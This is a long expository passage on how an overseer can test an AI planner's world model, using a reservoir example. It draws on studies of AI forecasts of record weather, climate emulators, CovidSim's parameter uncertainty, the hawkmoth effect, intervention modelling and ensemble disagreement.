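Some of these gains came from avoiding false alarms rather than foreseeing records. Two days ahead, about 99% of the heat advantage of Google's WeatherNext 2 at the record level came from days when no record fell, because it had given less probability to records that didn't happen. This is useful, since false alarms waste money and erode trust, but it is a different skill from predicting a disaster. The physics ensemble was also easier to beat because it forecast the most extreme heat records about eight times as often as they occurred. Only 28 heat cases went that far beyond the record. Each case is one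 grid cell at one time, so some may belong to the same heatwave. The evidence that AI can foresee records is more direct for cold. In the 203 cold cases that broke the record by at least two steps, WeatherNext 2's average score two days ahead was about half the physics ensemble's (0.38 against 0.74, where lower is better).

The other October reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), looked only at heat. It tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of Google's GenCast, on a finer grid. Three days ahead, the two models' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than the physics ensemble's. A standard statistical correction improved the physics ensemble's score by only 14%. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared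 with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. An ensemble could do well on that measure just by spreading its members very widely, but the AI systems forecast about as many records as occurred.

### How the choice of truth changes the ranking

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so both October studies relied on reconstructions of the weather. Wessel and colleagues used the state from which ECMWF starts its operational forecasts, and Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5. A record often appears in one dataset but not the other. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

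Which system performs best can depend on the dataset used to score the forecasts. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the AI systems lost much of their lead, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records three days ahead. Van Velthoven and colleagues switched from ERA5 to the operational data. All four AI systems had beaten the physics ensemble on general temperature accuracy against ERA5, but against the operational data, three of them had errors 43% to 61% larger than the physics ensemble's two days ahead. The exception was WeatherNext 2, which had trained partly on the operational data. After the switch, the AI systems mostly kept their advantage for heat well beyond the previous record, but those three generally did worse than the physics ensemble at the record itself.

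Wessel and colleagues therefore turned to readings from 5,778 weather stations. Neither AI system had trained on these readings directly, although both reconstructions draw on them. The AI systems led again, with Brier scores for records 7% to 10% better at three days ahead and 16% to 19% better at three and a half. An overseer can use the same approach. If a developer trained the reservoir model on readings from one gauge, readings from a second gauge test it better than more readings from the first.

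The October results are good evidence against the general claim that AI can't forecast record-breaking weather, at least for temperature. But both cover a single year, and neither settles whether AI can extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that a local record may resemble conditions elsewhere in a global model's training data. A heatwave unprecedented in London would be ordinary in Seville, and the model was trained on data from both. A stricter test would remove such extremes from the training data everywhere and retrain the model. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI models reproduced extremes within the range of their training data but failed on novel ones.

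### An ocean emulator in the climate of 6,000 years ago

In an experiment from August 2026, Subel and Zanna tested an emulator on a climate absent from its training data. An emulator is a network that learns to imitate a slower physics-based simulator. They trained theirs on about 290 years of simulated ocean under pre-industrial conditions, then gave it the surface winds, heat and sunlight of the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when a different orbit changed the Earth's seasons. The same simulator had already produced an ocean for that period, so they could compare the emulator's output with it.

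The researchers chose the mid-Holocene because it differs only moderately from the training data. Its patterns of forcing were new to the emulator, but in each region at most 0.01% of its temperature and salinity values lay outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a standard warming experiment.

The emulator did well near the surface. Its predicted change in the seasonal cycle at the tropical Pacific's surface had a correlation of 0.84 with the simulator's. In the top 500 metres of the Pacific, the correlation for seasonal change was 0.87, but the predicted change was only about two thirds as large as the simulator's. Emulators tested in the climates they had trained on got the size almost exactly right, so the new conditions caused the shortfall. The emulator did much worse on slow changes in deeper water, and its long-term response between 200 and 1,000 metres down had a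 correlation of 0.01 with the simulator's.

Subel and Zanna also ran two baselines that predicted the ocean's state from surface conditions alone, without using its earlier state. For the seasonal change in the upper Pacific, the baselines' correlations were only 0.13 and 0.27, which suggests that the emulator had learned something about how the ocean evolves. In the Southern Ocean, the simpler baseline's correlation for the long-term pattern was about the same as the emulator's (0.61 against 0.59), though it underestimated the size of the change more than the emulator did. Without the baselines, the emulator's correlation there would have looked like evidence that it had learned the ocean's dynamics.

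Lower average error did not guarantee better performance in the new climate. The researchers saved copies of their emulators at many stages of training. Most copies had test errors between 0.18 and 0.36 °C in familiar conditions, but their skill in the new climate varied widely. In some runs, the copies with lower error did worse there. In the Pacific, the average correlation for the two pre-industrial emulators fell from between 0.44 and 0.70 earlier to 0.21 and 0.12 late in training. A developer who followed the common practice of keeping the copy with the lowest test error could easily have chosen one that performed poorly in the new climate.

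The researchers noticed this decline in the mid-Holocene results, and then reported an earlier copy of the pre-industrial emulator. They didn't pick the best copy for any region, and they explain their choice. But the test still helped to select the model. Oreskes and colleagues saw the same shift from testing to tuning in hydrology. An overseer who uses a test to help select a model needs another unfamiliar climate or storm for the final check.

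### Why matching a simulator is not enough

The "true" mid-Holocene ocean in this experiment was itself the output of a model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, a review from October, stress that tests on held-out simulations establish fidelity to the simulator, not to the Earth. The relationship is simple:

|emulator − Earth| ≤ |emulator − simulator| + |simulator − Earth|.

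Testing an AI trained on a simulator against held-out simulations measures only how closely it matches the simulator. Suppose a reservoir simulator predicts that a storm of double the usual size will raise the water by 8 percentage points, and an AI trained on it predicts 8.2. The AI matches the simulator closely, but if such a storm would saturate the ground and raise the real reservoir by 12 points, both predictions are about 4 points too low.

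Tests against a simulator are still worth running because they can cover conditions that no one has observed and can reveal early that a model has copied the simulator badly. Tests against history cover only conditions that have already occurred. Beucler and colleagues describe a project in which AI models simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the observed sea temperatures. Several reproduced the main features of that period, though some underestimated the warming. When the researchers imposed conditions outside the historical range, such as a uniform change in sea temperature, the models' responses diverged. Their performance on the historical period had not shown which of them, if any, would be reliable under the new conditions.

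### Small changes that defeat a planner

A shift can be smaller than a new climate. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a software platform for testing learned world models. In one simulated task, Push-T, a planner has to push a T-shaped block into a target position. The team changed one feature at a time and recorded how often plans made with each of three world models succeeded.

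| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 51% | 20% |
| Colour of the background | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Size of the block | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% | 52% | 18% |

The same models had succeeded 94%, 78% and 92% of the time in the team's standard test, but it is fairer to compare the results with the lower starting figures in the table. Even by that comparison, most of the changes sharply reduced success rates. A new background colour cut the success rate of two models by almost nine tenths, although it has no effect on how the block moves.

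Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail. Maes and colleagues ran 256 plans in each of four settings, from familiar training data to random movements with every visual feature changed. Errors grew as the settings became less familiar, but within each setting the errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped. In Push-T, a tiny error in the block's position may be enough to ruin a plan. Models with lower prediction error did plan better in the RoboJEPA trials, but those trials compared the average errors of different models, while Maes and colleagues compared individual plans made with the same model. A low average error may help an overseer choose between models without showing which of the chosen model's plans will fail.

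Push-T is a toy task, and larger models may be less fragile. But an overseer can easily copy the method, because they already know that a harmless change should leave the plan the same. For the reservoir, an engineer could supply the water level in metres instead of feet, or swap the spillway camera's image for one taken from a slightly different angle. If the AI then switches from releasing the water to holding it, the overseer has found a defect without waiting for a storm.

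## Finding missing causes and wrong assumptions in the model

Changing the camera angle can reveal that a model depends on something irrelevant. A relevant cause that the model leaves out is harder to find, because nobody can vary an input the model doesn't have.

### Starting conditions, parameters and structure

Suppose a simple reservoir model predicts that the water level will rise by 0.1 percentage points for each millimetre of rain. The forecast may be wrong because of its starting conditions, for example if the gauge reads 90% when the true level is 91%. A parameter may be wrong, for example if the true rate is 0.12 points per millimetre. Or the model's structure may be wrong, for example if the rise also depends on whether the ground is frozen but the model omits this. Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about which causes and relations belong in the model.

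An engineer can run the model many times with different starting levels and rates. If the rate lies between 0.08 and 0.12, a 60 mm storm raises the water by 4.8 to 7.2 points. But if the true rate on frozen ground is 0.2, the same storm raises it by 12 points, far outside that range. No single rate fits both frozen and ordinary nights, and allowing rates of up to 0.2 would cover the frozen nights but make the forecasts for ordinary nights too vague to use. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) point out in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* that no set of parameter values can make a model perfect when its structure is wrong.

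Climate scientists face the same problem. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, distinguish uncertainty about a model's best settings from model inadequacy, where modellers know before running anything that no available settings would reproduce every relevant aspect of the climate. De Melo Viríssimo (2026), in *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information*, reports that uncertainty about the models accounts for most of the uncertainty in climate projections, yet researchers often leave "structural uncertainty" poorly defined. Researchers can explore some of this uncertainty by comparing differently built models, but all of these may omit the same cause.

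### The 940 parameters of CovidSim

In March 2020 the UK government relied partly on CovidSim, a computer model from Imperial College London, when it moved to suppressing the coronavirus. The model simulates individuals who meet at home, at work and in schools and universities. In 2021 a team of computational scientists published a study of how uncertainty in the model's inputs affects its predictions.

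CovidSim had 940 parameters. With advice from its developers, researchers varied 60 of them in exploratory runs and kept 19 for the main analysis. They gave each a plausible range, then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. Three parameters explained about half of the variation in predicted deaths in one scenario and two thirds in the other. These were the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the delay before infected people isolated, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

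The relative spread of the predictions was about three times that of the inputs in the scenario with stricter controls, and about twice in the other. For the stricter scenario, Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths. The team's runs averaged almost double that, and a few unlikely runs gave five or six times the original prediction. In the other scenario, a single run with the standard settings reached 50,000 deaths after about 600 days, but runs with other reasonable settings reached that number in less than 200.

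Even these wide ranges did not match the deaths the UK recorded. The simulated epidemic started too slowly, which suggests that the real one began earlier than the report assumed. The team varied only parameters and kept the model's structure fixed. Within each scenario, they also fixed the reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start) and the rules for when restrictions began and ended. The study therefore can't show how much of the error came from missing causes and how much from the wrong scenario.

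This doesn't discredit the original report, which didn't claim to match the death count of the following months. Its main message was that the country would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous. But an official who saw the results of all 3,000 runs could easily have mistaken their spread for all of the uncertainty.

### Climate trends that the models miss

An observed trend that almost no simulation reproduces is a stronger sign of a structural error. *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well climate models reproduce 27 trends and rates 10 as successes, 7 as partial successes, 6 as discrepancies and 4 as uncertain. The successes include the rise in global temperature and the growing frequency of marine heatwaves.

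The most prominent discrepancy is in the tropical Pacific, where the east has cooled relative to the west in recent decades, although most climate models predict the opposite. Of 495 simulations covering 1979 to 2023, only one had a trend as strong as the average observational estimate, and only 20 exceeded the lowest estimate. The simulations came from dozens of models and many starting conditions, so neither natural variability nor one team's choice of parameters easily explains the mismatch.

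It still doesn't prove that the models lack a cause. Simpson and colleagues list five possible explanations for such a mismatch:

- The models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and other outside influences.
- They misrepresent natural variability.
- Modellers gave them the wrong inputs.
- The observations are wrong.
- The comparison is unfair.

For example, researchers once reported that cold winter extremes in the Northern Hemisphere were increasing, contrary to the models. The increase disappeared when others accounted for changes in measurement coverage. The review also warns that discrepancies are easier to publish than successes, and that researchers who check enough trends will find some mismatches by chance.

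There is now evidence of a specific structural fault in how climate models represent the Pacific. Many models place a false second rain belt in the south-east Pacific, according to research described in a June conference report by CMIP (2026), the international project that compares climate models. The belt may block influences from higher latitudes that would otherwise cool the eastern Pacific. Models with finer grids tend to have less of this error and to reproduce the observed trends better. The explanation is provisional because only a few models have run at that resolution, but modellers can change and test the proposed mechanism.

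Agreement with observations can mislead too. One study found that an earlier generation of models reproduced the decline in Arctic sea ice only in simulations with too much global warming. In the Antarctic, sea ice expanded for 35 years and then fell to record lows, and some researchers argued that models and observations agreed better after this fall. Roach and Polvani (2026) disagreed after examining a large number of simulations.

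### How small structural errors can ruin a forecast

Frigg and colleagues argue that in nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to their causes, even a tiny structural error can make probability forecasts useless. Their example is a fish pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. A forecaster uses the equation

next week's r = 4r(1 − r),

but the fish actually follow

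next week's r = 0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two equations never differ by more than 0.005 over one week. If the pond starts 30% full, both give 54% after two weeks. After ten weeks, the forecaster's equation gives 4% and the true one gives 35%.

Small errors in the starting conditions also grow rapidly in weather forecasting, so forecasters run a model from many slightly different starting points and report probabilities. This works if the equation is right, but *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, by Bradley, Frigg and colleagues, shows that it doesn't help when the equation's structure is wrong. In the pond experiment, the researchers ran both equations from 1,024 starting points to get a probability forecast from each, and did this for 2,048 different sets of starting points. After eight weeks, the two forecasts agreed in only about a quarter of the cases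 and barely overlapped in almost half.

The four-week forecasts looked much better, so the researchers imagined a casino that used them to set its odds. Nine gamblers with no more information than the casino bet against it by a simple rule. The casino started with £1 million and went bust within 40 rounds in all 2,048 trials. It pays 1,000 times the stake on an outcome it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance, so it loses a lot of money if it underestimates the probability of rare events. Frigg and colleagues use the term "hawkmoth effect" for the damage a small structural error can do, by analogy with the butterfly effect.

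One pond can't show how common the effect is, but Frigg and colleagues cite mathematical results suggesting that many complex systems are structurally unstable, meaning that a slight change to their equations can greatly change their behaviour. They acknowledge that nobody has rigorously proved that probability forecasts for such systems must go wrong, but they think anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should have to show that it is stable.

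The philosopher Eric Winsberg and co-authors have disputed how widely the argument applies. *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017) accepts that structural error sometimes ruins a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but favours judging each case separately. In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022), Frigg and Smith reply that these criticisms fail, and restate their argument as a conditional claim about models whose dynamics are structurally unstable.

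The dispute affects how much trust to place in detailed projections. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a UK projection that gave a 50% chance that central London's summer rainfall would fall by 20–30% by 2080 under medium emissions. Frigg and his colleagues warned that structural error may seriously affect projections on such a small scale, but Winsberg thinks they overstated the problem.

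The case-by-case view is more useful for an overseer. The pond's equation amplifies small differences, but in many systems they only add up, as a small daily error in a reservoir's inflow does. Most early climate models were about right on global warming, despite their crude structure. But when the stakes are high, an overseer can reasonably ask for evidence that the forecast is stable. An engineer can slightly change the form of the model's equations and rerun the forecast. If the probabilities change a lot beyond the fifth day, the overseer shouldn't rely on them beyond that day. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the engineer may not have tried the change that matters.

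### Predicting what an intervention will do

Even a model that predicts the ordinary course of events perfectly can be wrong about the effect of an action. Suppose that the operators of another reservoir have always released half of the water that a storm brings in. Two models could describe the result:

Model A: rise = release
Model B: rise = inflow − release

If a storm brings in 12 points and the operators release 6, the level rises by 6. Both models predict this exactly and fit every other night in the records. But suppose the reservoir is 90% full and the operators hold all the water. Model A predicts that the level will stay at 90%, and Model B that it will reach 102% and overflow. More records of the same kind can't show which is right.

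Anyone who knows what a dam does would reject Model A, but a network trained only on the records would have no reason to. In a less familiar system, the overseer might have no reason to either. Model A represents a response to the storm as a cause of the rise, so a planner that used it would recommend holding the water.

*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI. A model may learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, but safety engineers need to know what would happen if visibility or a car's sensors got worse. For example, the collision rate in fog partly reflects human drivers who slow down, so it would mislead a planner considering full speed. Zou notes that developers don't typically design learned world models to represent causal relationships explicitly.

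Planners use the conditional probability p(next state | state, action), which a model can learn incorrectly from records of past actions. If people chose those actions for reasons that the recorded state leaves out, the model can mistake the effect of the reasons for the effect of the actions. Random actions avoid this problem because nothing in the situation influences them.

### Scoring projections when the assumptions fail

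A prediction about an intervention is conditional, so a bad result may mean the condition never came true. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub had this problem. It started in December 2020 to look further ahead than the Forecast Hub, and its teams projected what would happen under specified assumptions about vaccines, restrictions and new variants. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, evaluated its 14 public rounds, which covered 12 to 52 weeks each and usually had four scenarios.

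The evaluators checked the assumptions before scoring the projections. In half of the rounds, a variant that no scenario included became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. They excluded the weeks after that point. For the remaining weeks, they kept the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to the recorded vaccination rates and the measured properties of the variants. This left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week.

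On this selection, the Hub's combined projection had 39% less error than a no-change baseline for hospital admissions and 58% less for deaths. But its 95% intervals contained the outcome only about 79% of the time, and those of a typical individual model only about 40%. The intervals were too narrow even when the models' assumptions were roughly right. The combined projection also correctly identified only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing.

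The Delta wave shows why the separate check is useful. Most later estimates of how easily the variant spread fell within the range the scenarios had assumed, yet the projections for that period were the worst of all. Howerton and colleagues suggest several reasons, including a faster loss of vaccine protection than expected and changes in behaviour after cases fell in early summer. An overall score would not have shown that the assumption about transmission was sound and that the errors had other causes.

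A model can also score well by accident. The scenarios closest to reality should have produced the best projections, but in 43% of the comparisons they didn't, which suggests that some projections were right for the wrong reasons. Choosing the scenarios after the event also gives projections an advantage over ordinary forecasts. Howerton and colleagues suggest that rerunning the models with the true assumptions might be a better test. An overseer who has kept a frozen copy of an AI's model can rerun it this way.

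The evaluation didn't test the predicted difference between scenarios, which matters most when people are choosing what to do. One round compared the epidemic with and without vaccines for children, but only one of those futures could happen. A model might predict actual deaths well and still be wrong about how many deaths the vaccines prevented.

### When people react to the plan

People's behaviour is an especially unreliable part of a model because the plan itself can change it. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about models that governments used to choose economic policy. Those models relied on patterns in past data, but the patterns depended on what people expected the government to do.

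Suppose that unemployment falls by half a point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expect. In records from a period when everyone expected 2% inflation, unemployment is two points lower when inflation is 6% than when it is 2%. If a government therefore aimed for 6% inflation permanently, workers and companies would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly. Unemployment would then return to its usual level, because the pattern in the records held only while people didn't expect the higher inflation.

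An AI's plan for the reservoir could fail in the same way. Suppose a siren has reduced flood damage by 60% because residents moved their cars and livestock when they heard it. The AI proposes to keep the reservoir fuller and sound the siren before every storm. After 30 false alarms, many residents may ignore it, and the next overflow could then do more damage than the model predicts. Tests on past floods wouldn't reveal this, because the siren rarely sounded then.

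Lucas's critique doesn't apply to every relation in a model. The change in stored water will still equal inflow minus outflow whatever anyone believes, and people may react too slowly or too weakly to affect the decision. An overseer can mark each relation that depends on people's choices and ask what those people would do if they knew about the plan. Lucas's remedy was to model people's goals and expectations directly, so that their predicted behaviour changes with the policy, but the overseer then has to test that model too. Other software that adapts, such as a rival company's planner, can also change its behaviour in response to the plan.

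### A procedure for an AI's model

The overseer first lists the causes that the plan assumes, including anything it assumes will stay the same. The AI can draft this list, and operators and accident records may suggest causes it missed. The model's past errors can also reveal missing causes. If the model is complete, its errors should show no pattern when an engineer plots them against other variables. For example, if a flood model consistently predicts too small a rise in water level on freezing nights, frozen ground may be a missing cause.

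Next, an engineer removes or changes one cause at a time and reruns the planner. Suppose that making the ground frozen raises the predicted risk of overflow from 2% to 5%. This crosses the 3.1% limit in the decision record, so the overseer needs to know whether the ground is frozen. A change that leaves the risk at 2.1% matters much less. In a learned model, hiding an input may not remove the cause. If the engineer hides the soil-moisture reading, the network may still estimate the moisture from last week's rain. Retraining a copy without either input is a more thorough test.

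Small real interventions can then test the causal claims that matter most. When the other reservoir is only 60% full, its operators could toss a coin before each moderate storm to decide whether to hold the water, so that the release no longer depends on the size of the storm. If they hold the water when a storm brings in 12 points, Model A predicts a level of 60% and Model B predicts 72%, so a single night could show which prediction is right without risking a flood. But the trial wouldn't reveal a leak that opens only when the reservoir is nearly full, or show how residents respond to a permanent policy, since they may react differently to a short experiment.

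Some structural error will remain, so the forecast should include an explicit term for it:

outcome = model's prediction + discrepancy + measurement error.

The discrepancy is the error that remains even with the best parameter values. Suppose the model predicts that tonight's storm will raise the water to 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points from uncertain parameters. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of passing 100% is about 0.003%, so the AI recommends holding the water. But if past storms show a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 1 point, the combined standard deviation, ignoring measurement error, is √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.1 points. The risk is then 3.7%, which is above the limit, so the operators should release the water.

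Past errors may not be a good guide to the discrepancy in new conditions. Stainforth and colleagues argue that using past observations to turn the output of complex climate models into real-world probabilities is misleading, because the future climate will be unlike any scientists have observed. A storm twice as heavy as any on record poses a similar problem. The overseer can instead calculate how large the discrepancy would have to be to change the decision, which here is a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. The model's errors in ordinary storms are already larger than that, so the overseer has no good reason to rely on it for a storm this heavy.

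## Interpreting agreement and disagreement among several models

A model's past errors may be a poor guide to its structural error in new conditions, so modellers often run several models, called an ensemble, on the same question. The ensemble's spread is how much the models' answers differ.

Wide disagreement among models shows that at least one of them is far off. If one reservoir model predicts that the water will peak at 92% and another predicts 102%, at least one must be wrong by five points or more. Close agreement doesn't show that the models are right, because models that all leave out frozen ground can make similar predictions and all be wrong. Agreement is reassuring only if the models make their errors independently.

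### How shared errors limit an ensemble

Suppose N models have errors that average zero, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the models' average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Adding models shrinks the (1 − ρ)/N term but does not change ρ. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the equivalent number of independent models, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ). Twenty models with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent models, and adding more such models can never raise that number above two.

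The spread alone doesn't reveal the correlation. On average, the variance among the models' answers is σ²(1 − ρ), so models may agree because their errors are small or because they share them. Suppose 20 models predict an average peak of 98% full, and their answers have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, the risk of overflow depends heavily on ρ:

| Error correlation | Standard deviation of the average's error | Chance of passing 100% |
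|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 points | Practically zero |
| 0.5 | 0.72 points | 0.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 points | 17% |

With a limit of 3.1%, the operators could hold the water in the first two cases but should release it in the third. The overseer therefore has to estimate the correlation from outcomes that all the models tried to predict. Even then, the calculation assumes that the errors average zero, and averaging the models' predictions doesn't reduce a bias they all share.

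Biased or correlated errors can greatly reduce the benefit of combining models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) reports that combining 28 models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub brought an improvement of 34%, and calculates that the improvement would have been 97% if the models' errors had been unbiased and uncorrelated.

### Climate models with common ancestors

Climate scientists mostly build ensembles from whatever models exist. Research centres volunteer their models to CMIP, and nobody selects the models to cover the range of uncertainty. *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* (Jebeile and Crucifix, 2020) explains that critics call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Each centre tries to build the most accurate model it can, so Parker calls such an ensemble "a collection of best guesses". A set of best guesses tends to leave out unlikely but plausible outcomes, which may matter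 most to a high-stakes decision.

Many climate models are related. Some centres submit several models that share code, and centres borrow components from one another. For example, several models contain the same sea-ice model, CICE, so any error in it will appear in all of them.

Designing a better ensemble is hard because, although modellers can vary a parameter across its plausible range, there is no list of plausible model structures. Parker has pointed out that even with such a list, nobody would know how to take a representative sample from it.

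The CMIP6 generation of climate models showed why counting models can mislead. Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, judged that it was likely between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. *Past warming trend constrains future warming in CMIP6 models* (Tokarska, Stolpe and colleagues, 2020) found that 10 of the 29 CMIP6 models then available had sensitivities above that range.

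The team checked the models against the warming observed since 1981. They chose this period because the cooling effect of air pollution changed little during it, so greenhouse gases caused most of the trend. Seven of the ten highly sensitive models simulated warming inconsistent with the observations. Models that warmed faster in the recent past also tended to predict more future warming, so the team used the observed trend to adjust the projections. This reduced the median warming projected for 2050 under high emissions by more than 16%.

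In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC combined climate models' projections with observed warming and separate evidence about climate sensitivity, which reduced the influence of the overly sensitive models. For the previous generation of models, it had given the range containing the middle 90% of temperature projections only about a two-thirds chance of containing the truth, to allow for structural errors. An overseer can widen an ensemble's range in the same way, though how much to widen it is a matter of judgement.

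Adjustments based on a correlation across models are risky because, with a few dozen related models and thousands of variables to compare, some strong correlations will arise by chance. Tokarska and colleagues had a physical explanation for their correlation, which they found in two generations of models. But several other published relationships between today's climate and climate sensitivity were weaker in CMIP6 than in the generation where researchers first found them.

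### When agreement counts as confirmation

In a 2011 article, Parker asked when agreement among climate models should make people more confident in a prediction. It should if there is good reason to think that at least one of the models is correct about it, because a prediction they all share would then be correct. It also should if the models would be much less likely to agree on the prediction were it false. She concluded that neither argument worked for the climate ensembles of the time.

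Shared errors limit how much evidence agreement among models provides. Suppose each of five independent models is right 80% of the time about whether the reservoir will overflow. All five predict no overflow on 33% of safe nights (0.8⁵) and 0.03% of dangerous ones (0.2⁵), so this agreement is about 1,000 times as likely on a safe night. But if all five omit the same cause of overflow, and this makes them all predict no overflow on 10% of dangerous nights, their agreement is at most ten times as likely on a safe night. Adding more models with the same omission can't raise that limit.

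*Can we trust climate models?* (Hargreaves and Annan, 2014) accepts that agreement doesn't prove a prediction correct, but defends the models' broad results. All climate models rest on the same principles of fluid dynamics, thermodynamics and radiation, which have support outside climate modelling. The models also reproduce the broad pattern of temperatures in the last ice age, which modellers usually simulate only after they have finished building a model. Nobody has produced a credible model that fits the present climate but predicts a substantially different future, even though scientists could make their names by doing so.

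This is a version of what philosophers call a robustness argument. If models that use different simplifications give the same result, the simplifications probably aren't responsible for it. The result must come from what the models have in common, so the argument is only as strong as the independent evidence for those shared parts. Hargreaves and Annan acknowledge that convenience and social pressure might have led modellers to share too much theory and code, and that there is still little agreement on how to test this. They also limit their defence to broad patterns, because in many places the models disagree even on whether rainfall will rise or fall.

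The defence is convincing for global warming, where the common core is well-tested physics, but much weaker for learned world models, whose common core may be a training method and much of the same data. The lack of a credible rival model would also prove little if every company trained a similar network because that was the cheapest way to get a good product.

### Sixteen teams and one reopening decision

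Models can predict different numbers and still support the same decision. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 research groups, with 17 models between them, to compare four plans for a typical US county of about 100,000 people in spring 2020. The county could keep nonessential workplaces closed for six months, reopen them when new cases fell to 5% of their peak, reopen them two weeks after the peak, or reopen them immediately.

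The models' predictions varied greatly in size, but they generally ranked the options in the same order, with longer closures leading to fewer infections and deaths. In the combined projection, staying closed reduced the median number of infections from 48,100 to 8,527. The groups also submitted full probability distributions, so the combined projection could show risks that were not visible in the medians. For example, a county with 200 hospital beds had a 34% chance of running out if it reopened two weeks after the peak, and an 11% chance if it stayed closed.

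Shea's team had not expected the models to rank the options so consistently, because little was known about how well the measures worked. But the options ran from strict to loose, and almost any model in which people infect one another at work would rank them in that order. The models may therefore have agreed because they all shared an assumption, though it was a reasonable one in this case.

The team could compare only one option with real events. In 84 similar counties that kept stay-at-home orders in place, the median number of deaths was 48. The combined projection had a median of 73, and the middle half of its distribution ran from 12 to 228. The match is fair for such an uncertain time, but it doesn't test the predicted differences between options.

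The groups submitted two rounds of projections, and an independent facilitator led a discussion between them. The groups saw one another's first-round results without names, so that nobody would defer to a prestigious team. In that round, they had given very different figures for how many days workplaces would be closed if they never reopened during the six months, because some had counted from the start of the forecast and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of an emergency. In the second round they all gave the same figure. Their predictions of infections still varied widely, partly because they disagreed about how the virus spread.

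The discussion also revealed a badly chosen option. The organisers had proposed reopening when cases fell to 1% of their peak, but in several models cases never fell that far, so the organisers raised the threshold to 5%.

An overseer who compares AI models should check whether they define the outcome in the same way before treating a wide spread in their predictions as uncertainty about the world. One model might count water passing over the spillway as an overflow, while another counts only flooding in the town below. If the models still disagree after the overseer has settled the definition, and the disagreement changes which plan looks best, the overseer can look for a plan that works acceptably under every model.

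### Disagreement among learned world models

Engineers can build an ensemble of learned world models by training the same network several times from different random starting values. The models' predictions tend to agree where training data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so a planner can treat disagreement as a sign that the predictions may be wrong.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, developed an influential way of making an AI more cautious where its model is uncertain. It replaces the predicted reward for an action with

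predicted reward − λu,

where u estimates the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For the reservoir, λ could be the $1 million of flood damage. If the predicted risk of holding the water might be wrong by 0.5 percentage points, the penalty adds $5,000 to the expected cost, which rises from $20,000 to $25,000. Holding is still cheaper than releasing, at $31,000. If the risk might be wrong by 2 points, the cost of holding rises to $40,000 and the planner releases the water.

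Yu and colleagues proved that if u is always at least as large as the true error, the penalised total never exceeds what the AI's behaviour would really earn on average. They had no estimate that was sure to meet this condition, so they used the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicted. This measures how uncertain the individual predictions are, not how much they disagree. The method worked well on many simulated robot tasks, but in one it scored 24, while imitating the recorded actions scored 112.

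*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that, in a simulated hopping task, the ordinary variance of the ensemble's predictions tracked the true error better than the other penalties tested.

How well disagreement among models predicts their errors can depend on which actions the AI considers. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested five copies of a world model on a simulated running robot. When the actions came from a controller trained for the task, disagreement ranked the model's errors fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.68 (1 would be perfect). The correlation was only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when the actions were random. Disagreement was also informative for two other kinds of world model, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Adding a penalty for distance from the training data made the ranking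 slightly worse for both, although it had helped with the original model.

Ensemble disagreement can also be misleading over long plans. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied a common type of world model that predicts forward in a compressed internal state. Over many steps, its predictions tended to drift towards states well covered by its training data. The ensemble's disagreement could shrink even as its predictions moved further from the real environment. A reservoir model with this fault might start a 90-day forecast with an unprecedented storm and drift back to an ordinary winter, and all its copies might agree on the result.

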